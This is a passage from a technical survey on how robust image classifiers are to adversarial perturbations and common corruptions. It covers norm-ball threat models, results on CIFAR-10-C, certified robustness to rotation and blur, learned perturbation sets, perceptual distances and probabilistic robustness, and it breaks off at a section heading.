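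The ball is also convenient for testing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a way to apply the known label of x to every input very close to x. According to the paper, Goodfellow and colleagues intended the ball as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

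### Which real situation the ball describes

Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, doubted that robustness inside the ball had carried over beyond it. They criticised research that presented the ball as a model of an attacker. In well over fifty papers they found much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by at most ε in some ℓp norm. They looked for a real product or service that attackers would have reason to attack in this way and found no compelling example.

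Real attackers can do more than make small changes to a given image. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer designs the image from scratch, so there is no clean original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker can also wait for an unmodified image that the classifier gets wrong, and a defence that raises the error on clean images makes this easier.

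Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, with no limit on the size of each change. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries.

Accidental corruptions need not stay within the limits assumed for an attacker, but rounding to 8 bits does stay within a radius of 1/255, so a ball of that size models a corruption that occurs in practice.

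Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' view that a classifier with more errors on clean test images should count as less secure. He argued that clean test images often represent actual use poorly, and that the tester should estimate how often attacks occur. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defence made up for its loss of clean accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

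### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues offered a reason to expect that robustness inside the ball and accuracy under heavy noise would improve together. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the clean image x. As in the proof for randomised smoothing, only the part of the Gaussian noise that points straight at the boundary matters. With standard deviation σ, the share of noisy copies that cross the boundary is μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives

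d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from x. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 5.5 away, or 24 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would lie 0.17 away. The distance to the noisy copies grows with the number of dimensions but the distance to the boundary does not, so in high dimensions errors that are rare in noise can still be very close to x.

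The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on several networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most results were close to the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were labelled "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error of another class at 0.024, so measuring one kind of error under noise can miss closer errors of other kinds.

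Worst-case robustness is also a much stricter requirement than robustness to random noise. The formula implies that a classifier with a flat boundary, whose nearest error lies at the leaderboard radius of 0.5, fails on only about one in 3.5 million noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Networks trained on noise fail far more often. One trained at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

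The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers curved boundaries. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bounds the distance from the noisy copies, not from the clean image x. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly on the images more than 5.7 from x. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the copies are then errors and a typical copy lies within 0.2 of an error, as the theorem requires, but x is 5.7 from the nearest error. A non-zero error rate in noise therefore does not prove that the clean image has an adversarial example nearby.

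### Why the formula does not cover blur or fog

Unlike Gaussian noise, which has no preferred direction, fog and blur move an image in a direction that depends on the picture and the corruption. The heaviest fog in CIFAR-10-C moves an image by about 10 on average. If a movement of that size were in a random direction, its component towards a flat boundary would have a standard deviation of 10/√3072 ≈ 0.18, and an image 0.23 from the boundary would cross it about 10% of the time. Moving the boundary out to 0.46 would reduce this to 0.5%. So a small gain in distance can prevent many errors far outside the ball.

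If a tenth of the fog's movement points at the boundary, the image moves 1.0 in that direction and crosses the boundary in both cases. Training can also push the boundary away from x while turning it towards the fog, which lowers accuracy in fog even though the nearest error is farther away.

Robustness inside the ball can also fail to extend to noise. The adversarially trained MNIST network is very robust inside its ball, but Ford and colleagues found that it scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. With "pepper" noise on a random 20% of the pixels, it scored 27.5%, against 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to round each pixel to ink or paper, like the classifier described earlier, and this gives little protection against larger changes.

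### Measured gains on common corruptions

On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and one trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities except in the last two rows.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
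| All 15 types tested | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Fog, highest severity | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Contrast, highest severity | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 4.6 points but lowered accuracy on seven of the 15 corruption types. The average rose because large gains on noise and frosted glass outweighed these losses.

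Kireev and colleagues suspected that 8/255 was too large a radius for improving accuracy on corrupted images. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, at several ℓ∞ radii. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% at radius 1/255 and 73.8% at 8/255. A large radius lowers accuracy on clean images, and the loss carries over to corrupted ones. Different networks and training settings may explain why 8/255 helped in one study and not in the other.

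The next table gives their accuracies in per cent, using the best radius or noise level for each method. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth class of ImageNet. AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of each training image, and the version here also penalises the network for giving different outputs on different blends of the same image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
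|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| AugMix with penalty | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, training within a tiny ball helped against corruptions at distances many times its radius. On the larger photographs, the gain was 0.2 points for ℓ∞ and 0.9 for ℓ2, while AugMix gained nearly 12. The results for Gaussian noise overstate how well it generalises, because the test corruptions include Gaussian noise. Kireev and colleagues chose the radii using results on the test corruptions, though they report that using the separate validation corruptions gave the same outcome.

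ℓ2 adversarial training improved average performance on each of the four groups of corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but training with Gaussian noise on every image did not improve all four. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the noise. Gaussian noise of a given σ almost always has about the same length, so a network trained only on images with this noise learns to handle that length and does worse on weaker or stronger noise. Adversarial training also covers the inside of the ball. Leaving half of the training images free of Gaussian noise reduces the problem. On fog and contrast, every method compared did worse than standard training, though AugMix was not among them.

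Whether the gain on corrupted images outweighs the loss on clean ones depends on how often corruption occurs, as in Goodfellow's argument about attackers. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training loses 1.8 points on clean images and gains 8.1 on corrupted ones, so it raises average accuracy if more than about 18% of the images in use are corrupted in the way the benchmark assumes. For ℓ2 training on ImageNet-100, the threshold is 25%.

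### Random noise from several norms

Siedel and colleagues trained three network architectures on random noise drawn from various ℓp balls, instead of using the worst point in the ball. They then tested the networks on random noise from nine norms and on 15 corruption types that are not pixel noise, such as blur and fog. The table shows the change in error on Tiny ImageNet compared with standard training, in percentage points and averaged over the architectures. Negative numbers are improvements.

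| Noise in training | Clean images | Random noise from nine norms | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, size 2 | +0.02 | −2.96 | +0.82 |
| ℓ∞, size 0.04 | +0.77 | −4.47 | +2.22 |
| Nine norms, ten sizes each | +1.46 | −14.67 | −0.46 |
| ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, ten sizes each | +0.41 | −15.52 | −0.74 |
| Nine norms, the five smallest sizes | −0.14 | −12.13 | −0.79 |

Training on ℓ∞ noise alone reduced the error on noise but increased it on the other corruptions. Training on mixtures of norms reduced both errors, but the error on the other corruptions fell by less than one point. On the two CIFAR data sets, mixtures reduced the error on the other corruptions by 3.5 to 5 points.

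The benefit can disappear when training already includes stronger image transformations. On CIFAR-100, one network trained with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen transformation to each image, had an error of 33.3% on the corruptions other than noise. Adding the mixture of nine norms and ten sizes raised that error to 37.3%.

Robustness carried over between norms, except for ℓ0. Training on ℓ0.5 or ℓ1 noise even protected against ℓ∞ noise better than training on ℓ∞ noise did. Siedel and colleagues found that random noise from neighbouring norms often falls in the same region of the input space, but ℓ0 noise, which changes a few values drastically, almost never does. Testing on many norms is therefore partly redundant.

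### Fine detail or resemblance

*Spatial frequency*, the fineness of the wave patterns that make up a picture, may explain the uneven gains. Broad gradients have low frequencies and fine stripes have high ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training and training on noisy images teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. This helps against noise, which mostly disturbs fine detail, but hurts under fog and low contrast, which mainly change the broad patterns.

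One experiment added a single wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Two networks trained for robustness handled high frequencies much better than the ordinary network, but the lowest frequencies slightly worse. With random noise of norm 8 confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

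However, Yin and colleagues also found a case that frequency does not explain. They trained a network on "fog noise", which has the same average strength as fog in every wave pattern but is otherwise random. The network became more robust to single low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% under the heaviest fog and by five points under the lightest. One difference is that fog also weakens the contrast of the scene, which random noise does not. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive vary with the data set, the training method and the architecture, so Yin and colleagues' results need not hold for every network.

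Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed instead that training on altered images helps with a corruption when some of them resemble images with that corruption. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred. Networks trained on such overlays did much better under motion blur, although no training image contained motion blur. Training on colour changes did not help.

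To measure resemblance, they described each transformation t by the average change that it causes in the last hidden layer of a network,

F(t) = average over images x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ],

where h(x) is the list of numbers in that layer. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average F to the closest F among 100,000 transformations sampled from the training method. Taking the closest one makes sense because rare examples are enough. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

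They trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. The rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but not for brightness. They then built a benchmark of new corruptions that are far from the old ones by the same measure. Methods designed to improve robustness did significantly worse on it, though some still beat standard training.

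Resemblance explains better than frequency why training on fog noise doesn't help with fog, since fog noise presumably does not look much like fog. But resemblance doesn't explain why accuracy on fog drops so far below that of an ordinary network. Frequency could explain the drop, because the network may have learned to ignore the broad patterns. The two accounts are compatible, and Mintun and colleagues say that frequency can affect the error independently of resemblance. Neither account obviously explains why tiny adversarial changes help with blur, and the geometry of the boundary is a better candidate for explaining that.

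Most of these networks are small by current standards and were trained on small data sets, so the size of the gains may not carry over to large pretrained models. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2021 result that pretraining on a very large collection of captioned images can itself improve accuracy on common corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls adding transformed images to the training data a dominant direction in work on corruption robustness, and reports that features that withstand noise or fog become scarcer in deeper layers.

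### A gain is not a guarantee

The error-rate inequality does not include any of the measured gains. Its α term counts every input outside N(x) as a possible error, so the bound is the same for a network that handles fog well and one that always fails in fog. The bound can even rank networks in the wrong order, since the network most robust inside the ball is not always the most accurate on corrupted images, as Kireev and colleagues found.

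An average gain also applies only to the benchmark's mix of corruptions. In Ford and colleagues' results, adversarial training gained 4.6 points on average but lost 32.4 under the heaviest fog. If more than about 12% of the corrupted images in deployment show such fog and the rest match the benchmark average, the ordinary network is the better choice.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing robustness to corruptions that nobody can list in advance by leaving whole families of transformations out of training and testing on them. Mintun and colleagues present evidence that excluding a particular corruption is not enough if the training data still contains something that looks like it.

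## Neighbourhoods built from transformations, learned models and perception

Foggy and blurred images lower the error-rate bound only if they lie inside N(x), and a norm ball large enough to contain them also contains pictures of other objects. A different way to draw the set is to limit the settings of the corruption instead of the change in the pixels. In the earlier notation, where c_φ(x) is the image that a corruption program makes from x with settings φ, the neighbourhood becomes

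N(x) = { c_φ(x) : φ in K },

where K is the range of settings that the analyst allows. The set can extend far from x in a few directions and leave out everything that no setting produces.

### Rotations of up to 10 degrees

For rotation the only setting is an angle θ, and K might run from −10° to 10°. A program rotates a picture by working backwards. For each position in the new picture, it calculates where that point lay in the old one. If the position is u places to the right of the centre and v places above it, the source point is

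( u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ ).

For a pixel 15 places to the right of the centre, a rotation of 10° gives a source point 14.77 places to the right and 2.60 places below. No pixel lies exactly there, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, an average of the four surrounding pixels that gives nearer pixels more weight. The four weights range from 0.09 to 0.47.

Suppose the picture is black from the centre row upwards and white below it. For angles between 0° and 10°, the new value of this pixel is

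p(θ) = min(1, 15 sin θ).

The ℓ∞ distance rises from 0 to 1 over the first 3.8° of tilt and then stays there. A small tilt, described by a single number, is therefore enough to produce the largest possible ℓ∞ distance.

A grid search like that of Engstrom and colleagues leaves the angles between the grid points untested. A proof has to enclose the whole curve p(θ), for every pixel. The tool DeepG encloses each curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps, which look like this for the upper line of the example:

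1. Sample some angles and find the line that lies on or above all the sampled values with the smallest average gap. At 0°, 5° and 10° the values are 0, 1 and 1, and 0.2θ is one of the best lines.
2. Find a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. Here the limit is 0.2 per degree.
3. Raise the line until it lies above the entire curve. At 3.8° the line gives 0.76 while the pixel has already reached 1, so the line must rise by 0.236. Checking the midpoints of 100 equal pieces of the range, and adding 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for the angles in between, gives a safe rise of 0.241.

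The same procedure gives the lower line. The verifier then passes the lines through the network as it does the linear bounds described earlier. Containment here means that θ lies within its limits.

Splitting the range into pieces makes the lines much tighter. Between 0° and 10°, the best lower line for the example runs up to 0.62 below the curve. Between 3° and 4°, where the curve bends, the largest gap is 0.04, and it is smaller in the other pieces.

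Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues replaced DeepG's iterative calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for many pixels at once. The table gives rotation results for their version, Super-DeepG. Accuracies are in per cent, and a dash marks a figure they did not report.

| Data set and range | Training for certified rotation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
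|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | no | 98.0 | 98.0 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | no | 74.0 | 65.0 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | yes | 80.5 | 63.1 | 0.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ±5° | no | – | 18.0 | 3.73 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ±5° | yes | 26.0 | 13.0 | 1.28 |

The rows without special training cover only 100 images each. In the first CIFAR-10 row, at most nine of the 74 correctly classified images can fail at some angle. DeepG certified the same 65 per cent but took about 40 minutes per image. Part of the difference in running time comes from the hardware, because DeepG doesn't support graphics processors and ran on a CPU.

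The networks with special training come from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a verifier fast enough to run during training. The verifier bounds each operation in the rotation formula separately, which saves time but loosens the result. On the CIFAR-10 network without special training, it certified at most 23% of the images, however finely Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues split the range. The method relies on training networks so that they can be certified even with loose bounds.

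For larger networks, searching for a worst-case transformation is easier than proving robustness. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) searched for the worst combination of rotation, scaling and similar changes using only the classifier's outputs. The search took a few seconds per image on average for a standard ImageNet network. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, those with more parameters tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped more than extra width.

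All these results concern images that a program makes from x. When a real camera tilts, new parts of the scene enter at the corners, and the sensor records new pixel values instead of interpolating them from the pixels of x. The tilted photograph therefore lies near N(x) but usually not in it. An analyst could cover the difference by adding a small norm ball around every rotated image, but would have to measure how large that ball must be.

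### Votes over random blurs

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, adapts randomised smoothing to transformations. Its smoothed classifier applies the transformation with random settings, instead of adding noise to the pixels, and takes a vote over the resulting predictions.

Gaussian blur suits this method because blurring twice has the same effect as one stronger blur. If the strength is the square of the blur's width in pixels, strengths simply add up. Suppose the classifier blurs each copy with a random strength t from an exponential distribution with mean s, and label A receives at least a share pA of the votes at the clean image x. The certificate for a camera that has already blurred the image with strength a then follows from their general theorem:

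1. The copies of the blurred image x' are copies of x with total strength a + t.
2. Every total strength above a now occurs e^(a/s) times as often as it did at x, and lower ones no longer occur.
3. The share of votes against A was at most 1 − pA, so it is now at most e^(a/s) × (1 − pA).
4. A keeps its majority if this is below one half, which means a < s × ln( 1 / (2(1 − pA)) ).

With pA = 0.99 and s = 4, the limit is 4 × 3.91 ≈ 15.6. Strength is roughly the square of the blur's width in pixels, so a strength of 4 is a blur about 2 pixels wide, and the certificate covers blurs up to about 4 pixels wide. On finely striped images, a blur that wide moves the input far outside any useful ℓ2 ball. Li and colleagues compared several distributions of equal variance and found that the exponential one generally certified the largest range. As with Gaussian noise, the classifier estimates pA by sampling,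 so the guarantee is statistical.

The proof assumes that the blur is Gaussian. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point into a disc, and a moving camera spreads it along a line, so both can take the image out of N(x). An engineer cannot simply replace the Gaussian with a disc in the derivation, because blurring twice with a disc does not give another disc.

Li and colleagues also certified changes of brightness and contrast, sideways shifts, and combinations of these with blur. Such guarantees are useful because ordinary networks can be fragile to these changes. For example, random brightness changes within ±40% reduced one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. However, the brightness formula adds the same amount to every pixel value, while a real image file keeps values between 0 and 1. Brightening a sky pixel of value 1 by 0.1 and then darkening it by 0.1 leaves 0.9 in the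 file, but the formula gives 1. For images with very bright or dark areas, the certified set therefore differs from what a camera produces.

Rotating a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. The same happens with shifts. Shifting a single white pixel on a black background sideways by half a pixel twice leaves the values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas shifting it by a whole pixel once leaves 0, 1 and 0.

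For rotation, Li and colleagues therefore returned to Gaussian noise and covered the curve of rotated images with a chain of ℓ2 balls. They rotate the image to sampled angles, compute the smoothing radius at each, and check that every angle in between gives an image inside one of these balls. Suppose each radius is 1.16, as in the earlier example, and the image moves by at most 5 in ℓ2 distance per degree. If the sampled angles are 0.4° apart, every rotated image is within 0.2 × 5 = 1 of a sampled one, which is less than the radius, so 50 sampled angles cover the range from −10° to 10°. It is difficult to prove the limit on how far the image moves between samples.

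With this method they certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images for all rotations within ±30°. They believed this was the first substantial result of its kind at that scale. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues exclude such methods from their comparison because they want guarantees that hold with certainty.

### Generators that imitate a corruption

Some corruptions have formulas too complicated for a verifier. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, trains a small network to approximate such a formula. The sensor manufacturer supplied a model of how a target appears on the sensor, with four settings: two for position, one for the spread of the blur and one for intensity. The small network turns these four numbers into a 5×5-pixel patch. Placing it in front of the detector gives a single network whose input region is a four-dimensional box, which an ordinary verifier can handle.

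The imitation differs from the manufacturer's formula, but *veriFIRE* treats the difference as negligible because it is small compared with the sensor's own noise. For the proof to carry over to the formula, the difference must be small at every setting in the box, and the detector must not react to differences of that size. For the proof to apply to the actual sensor, the formula must also match that sensor.

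Generators can also tighten the bounds on pixel values. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) used a generator to represent the rotated and shifted versions of 100 MNIST digits. Its upper and lower bounds were about 40% closer together than DeepG's.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, used a generator where nobody has a formula at all. Their starting point is a collection of pairs, each with a clean image and a corrupted version of it. From these they train a network g that takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, called the latent code, and produces a corrupted image. The neighbourhood is

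N(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

This neighbourhood is again defined by an ℓ2 ball, but the ball now limits the code instead of the input. Projected gradient descent works as before, because projecting a code back into the ball takes almost no computation.

The generator g is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, a second network takes both images of a pair and encodes the difference between them, and g learns to rebuild the corrupted image from this code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a distribution that depends only on the clean image, so that codes in the ball produce plausible corruptions even when no corrupted image is available. Wong and Kolter proved that if training succeeds well enough, the ball contains a close match for each corrupted image. They add that zero error may be unachievable in practice.

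The CIFAR-10 experiment used the 12 types of blur, weather and digital corruption in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. On test images, the average error of the best match was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on values between 0 and 1, it corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about √(0.005 × 3072) ≈ 3.9. That is much less than the average distance to the clean image for the heaviest fog, which is 10.2, but almost eight times the leaderboard radius of 0.5. The corrupted images thus lie near the learned set but outside it, so robustness on the set does not guarantee that they are classified correctly.

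The next table gives accuracies in per cent. The last two columns show accuracy after a search for the worst code within the radius.

| Training | Clean images | The 12 corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random outputs of the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
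| On the worst outputs of the generator | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 48.1 | 20.6 |

In their text, Wong and Kolter compare a worst-case accuracy of 66% at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for training on the corrupted images, but their table gives the second figure for radius 10.2. The fair comparisons are 66.1% with 37.2% at radius 3.9 and 55.6% with 17.8% at radius 10.2. Even these favour the generator, because the test searches the same learned set that the winning network trained on.

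The average accuracies are better evidence that the generator is useful, because they were measured on corrupted images that it did not make. Training on its outputs gave an average accuracy about 3 points higher on the 12 corruptions than training on the corrupted images directly. Training on random outputs worked as well as training on the worst ones, so the variety of the generated images probably matters more here than searching for the worst.

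Accuracy on the three unseen corruptions rose from 85.0% to 89.9%, but this doesn't show that the learned set contains them. These three (one blur, one weather effect and one digital effect) come from the same groups as the training corruptions, so some resemblance is likely, and the findings of Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance alone can produce such a gain. Testing whether the set contains them would require searching it for the best match to each one, as Wong and Kolter did for the known corruptions.

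The radius matters even for known corruptions. Wong and Kolter chose radii of 3.9 and 10.2 because half and three quarters of the codes, respectively, lie within them. At the larger radius, the exceedance probability α is about 25% before counting the generator's errors, unless other codes inside the ball match the remaining images.

They also applied the method to 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material shown in each part of the picture. Compared with training on the photographs themselves, training on the worst generated lighting raised worst-case accuracy at the largest radius from 27.1% to 35.4%. However, it lowered accuracy on the real lighting conditions from 45.2% to 41.7%, so training on the photographs is the better choice for average accuracy.

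Randomised smoothing can use random codes instead of random pixels, and Wong and Kolter report certificates obtained this way. In use, the classifier receives x', and unlike with Gaussian blur, corrupting x' again with a random code generally does not produce an image that another code would have made from x. A vote over codes therefore certifies the classifier's behaviour as the code varies around a known clean image. Extending the certificate to a classifier that sees only x' requires a further argument.

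### Changes to an image network's weights

Calian and colleagues need no pairs for training. As described earlier, their method, AdversarialAugment, passes the clean image through an existing image-to-image network after altering the network's weights. The limit applies to each layer separately. If φᵢ is the list of weights in layer i and δᵢ the change to it, then

‖δᵢ‖₂ / ‖φᵢ‖₂ ≤ ν for every layer i.

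Projected gradient descent searches for the change that most increases the classifier's loss. With ν = 0.015, a 1.5% change, the images varied noticeably but usually still showed the same object. A further check weakens any change that makes the image too unlike the original, as measured by structural similarity.

Training that combined the method with AugMix and DeepAugment achieved the best result on CIFAR-10-C, a mean error of 7.83%. DeepAugment also alters the weights of image networks, but by hand-written rules rather than by search. The table gives the mean errors in per cent.

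| Training | Without AdversarialAugment | With AdversarialAugment |
|---|---|---|
| No other method | 29.37 | 15.47 |
| AugMix | 12.26 | 9.40 |
| DeepAugment | 11.94 | 12.37 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99 | 7.83 |

Adding the search to AugMix and DeepAugment lowered the error by 0.16 points, so nearly all of the record result comes from those two methods. The whole gain came from digital corruptions, while the errors on noise and weather rose. Used alone, the search halved the standard error but did worse than either AugMix or DeepAugment.

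The search contributed more on ImageNet-C, where Calian and colleagues used four image networks together on photographs reduced to 128×128 pixels. The error relative to AlexNet was 70.05% with AugMix and DeepAugment, and fell to 62.90% when the search was added. The choice of image network also matters. On CIFAR-10, two of the four blurred the small pictures so strongly that training with either one alone reduced clean accuracy below 80%.

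None of these figures is a certificate, because the search may miss the worst weights. Coverage is also uneven. The two networks that Calian and colleagues tested for coverage reproduced most corruptions well, but not brightness or snow. Label preservation depends on ν, which they chose using similarity scores, not human labels.

### Distances measured inside a network

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, keeps the idea of a ball but changes the distance. It compares two images by the numbers that they produce inside an image-recognition network. If h_l(x) is the list of numbers in layer l, then

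d(x, x')² = Σ over layers l of w_l × ‖h_l(x) − h_l(x')‖₂².

The weights w_l come from people's judgements about which images look more alike. Kireev and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10-C, LPIPS distance grows more steadily with severity and follows the error rate more closely than ℓ2 distance does. But LPIPS does not reliably measure harm. In the tests on damaged documents described earlier, pixelation and frost at the same LPIPS level had very different effects on accuracy.

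In perceptual adversarial training, the attacker looks for the most damaging image with d(x, x') ≤ ε. This is harder than an attack in a norm ball, because no formula gives the nearest point of an LPIPS ball. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 with two approximations. One repeatedly estimates the nearest point, and the other subtracts a distance penalty from the attacker's objective. Both take about ten steps per image, which makes training slow.

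Kireev and colleagues removed the difficulty by letting the attacker change the numbers inside the network directly. The changes in each layer must stay within an ℓ2 ball, but no actual image has to produce them. In the earlier one-number network, where h₁ = 2x and h₂ = x, the margin h₁ − h₂ − 0.3 is 0.2 at x = 0.5. Suppose the limit on changes in the first layer is 0.2. Changing x moves h₁ and h₂ in the same direction, so within the limit the margin stays above 0.11. An attacker who changes h₁ and h₂ directly can lower h₁ while raising h₂, which reduces the margin by up to 0.28 and changes the label.

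The relaxed attack is therefore stronger than necessary, but needs only one step. Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4 hours for a fast version of the earlier method and 0.8 hours for standard training. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Perceptual, fast version | 80.6 | 45.2 |
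| ℓ2 adversarial | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| Perceptual, relaxed | 84.1 | 48.8 |
| AugMix with penalty | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with penalty, and perceptual, relaxed | 89.6 | 61.1 |

Changing the distance gained less than a point over ℓ2 training on either data set. More usefully, it adds one to two points to AugMix. The figure for the fast version on ImageNet-100 is not a fair test, because Kireev and colleagues used already trained networks and could not adjust the radius. Calian and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 76.5% (an error of 23.51%) on CIFAR-10-C for perceptual adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues reached 80.6% after choosing a smaller radius suited to common corruptions.

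A distance computed by a neural network has the weaknesses of neural networks. The kind of search that Szegedy and colleagues used to change a label can also target the numbers in h_l. It might find a barely visible change that makes the distance large, which would put a harmless image outside N(x), or a change of object that leaves the distance small, which would break label preservation. In an extreme case, if the only number compared is max(0, x − 1), all inputs below 1 are at distance 0 from each other, so even a ball of radius 0 around x = 0 has no lower limit.

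The relaxed method computes distance from the layers of the network being trained, so the distance also changes during training. Kireev and colleagues had to choose new limits for each layer because the weights based on human judgements no longer applied. Their results show that the training helps, but the final network has no robustness guarantee within the original LPIPS ball. Projected displacement, the 2025 measure described earlier, needs no distance network but depends on the training examples.

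### A tolerated share of failures

All the neighbourhoods so far count an input as a failure if a single allowed corruption causes an error. Probabilistic robustness instead asks how often the errors occur. For each clean input x, let Q(x) be a probability distribution of corrupted inputs. The classifier is robust at x, with tolerance κ, if

P over x' from Q(x) of ( f(x') ≠ y(x) ) ≤ κ.

No bounded set is necessary, so Q(x) can be Gaussian noise without clipping.

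Sampling is enough to test the condition, using the same calculation as for the exceedance probability. The size of the network affects only the time each run takes. Ruling out very rare failures takes many runs. For a tolerance of one in a million, each input needs about three million runs, all without an error.

Averaging the failure rate over all inputs gives one minus the corruption robustness of Hendrycks and Dietterich, but applying the tolerance to each input separately also captures how failures are spread across inputs. Suppose one classifier fails on 1% of the corruptions of every image, and another fails on every corruption of 1% of the images and on no corruption of the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. With a tolerance of κ = 0.5%, the first classifier is robust on no image and the second is robust on 99% of them.

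If a share q of the inputs fails the condition, the error rate under these corruptions is at most q + κ. To bound the error rate in deployment, add the label-change probability β and the average total variation distance between Q(x) and the corruptions that actually occur. The bound now relies on an assumption about how often each corruption occurs instead of one about which corruptions are in the set. If fog makes up 1% of Q(x) but 30% of the corruptions in use, a classifier that always fails in fog can satisfy the condition with κ = 1% on every image and still be wrong 30% of the time.

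Statistical approaches of this kind date back at least to 2018 work by Webb, Rainforth and others, and the 2026 certificates for language models mentioned earlier are a recent example. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead uses probability to tighten the linear bounds inside a verifier.

### Unlimited movement in random directions

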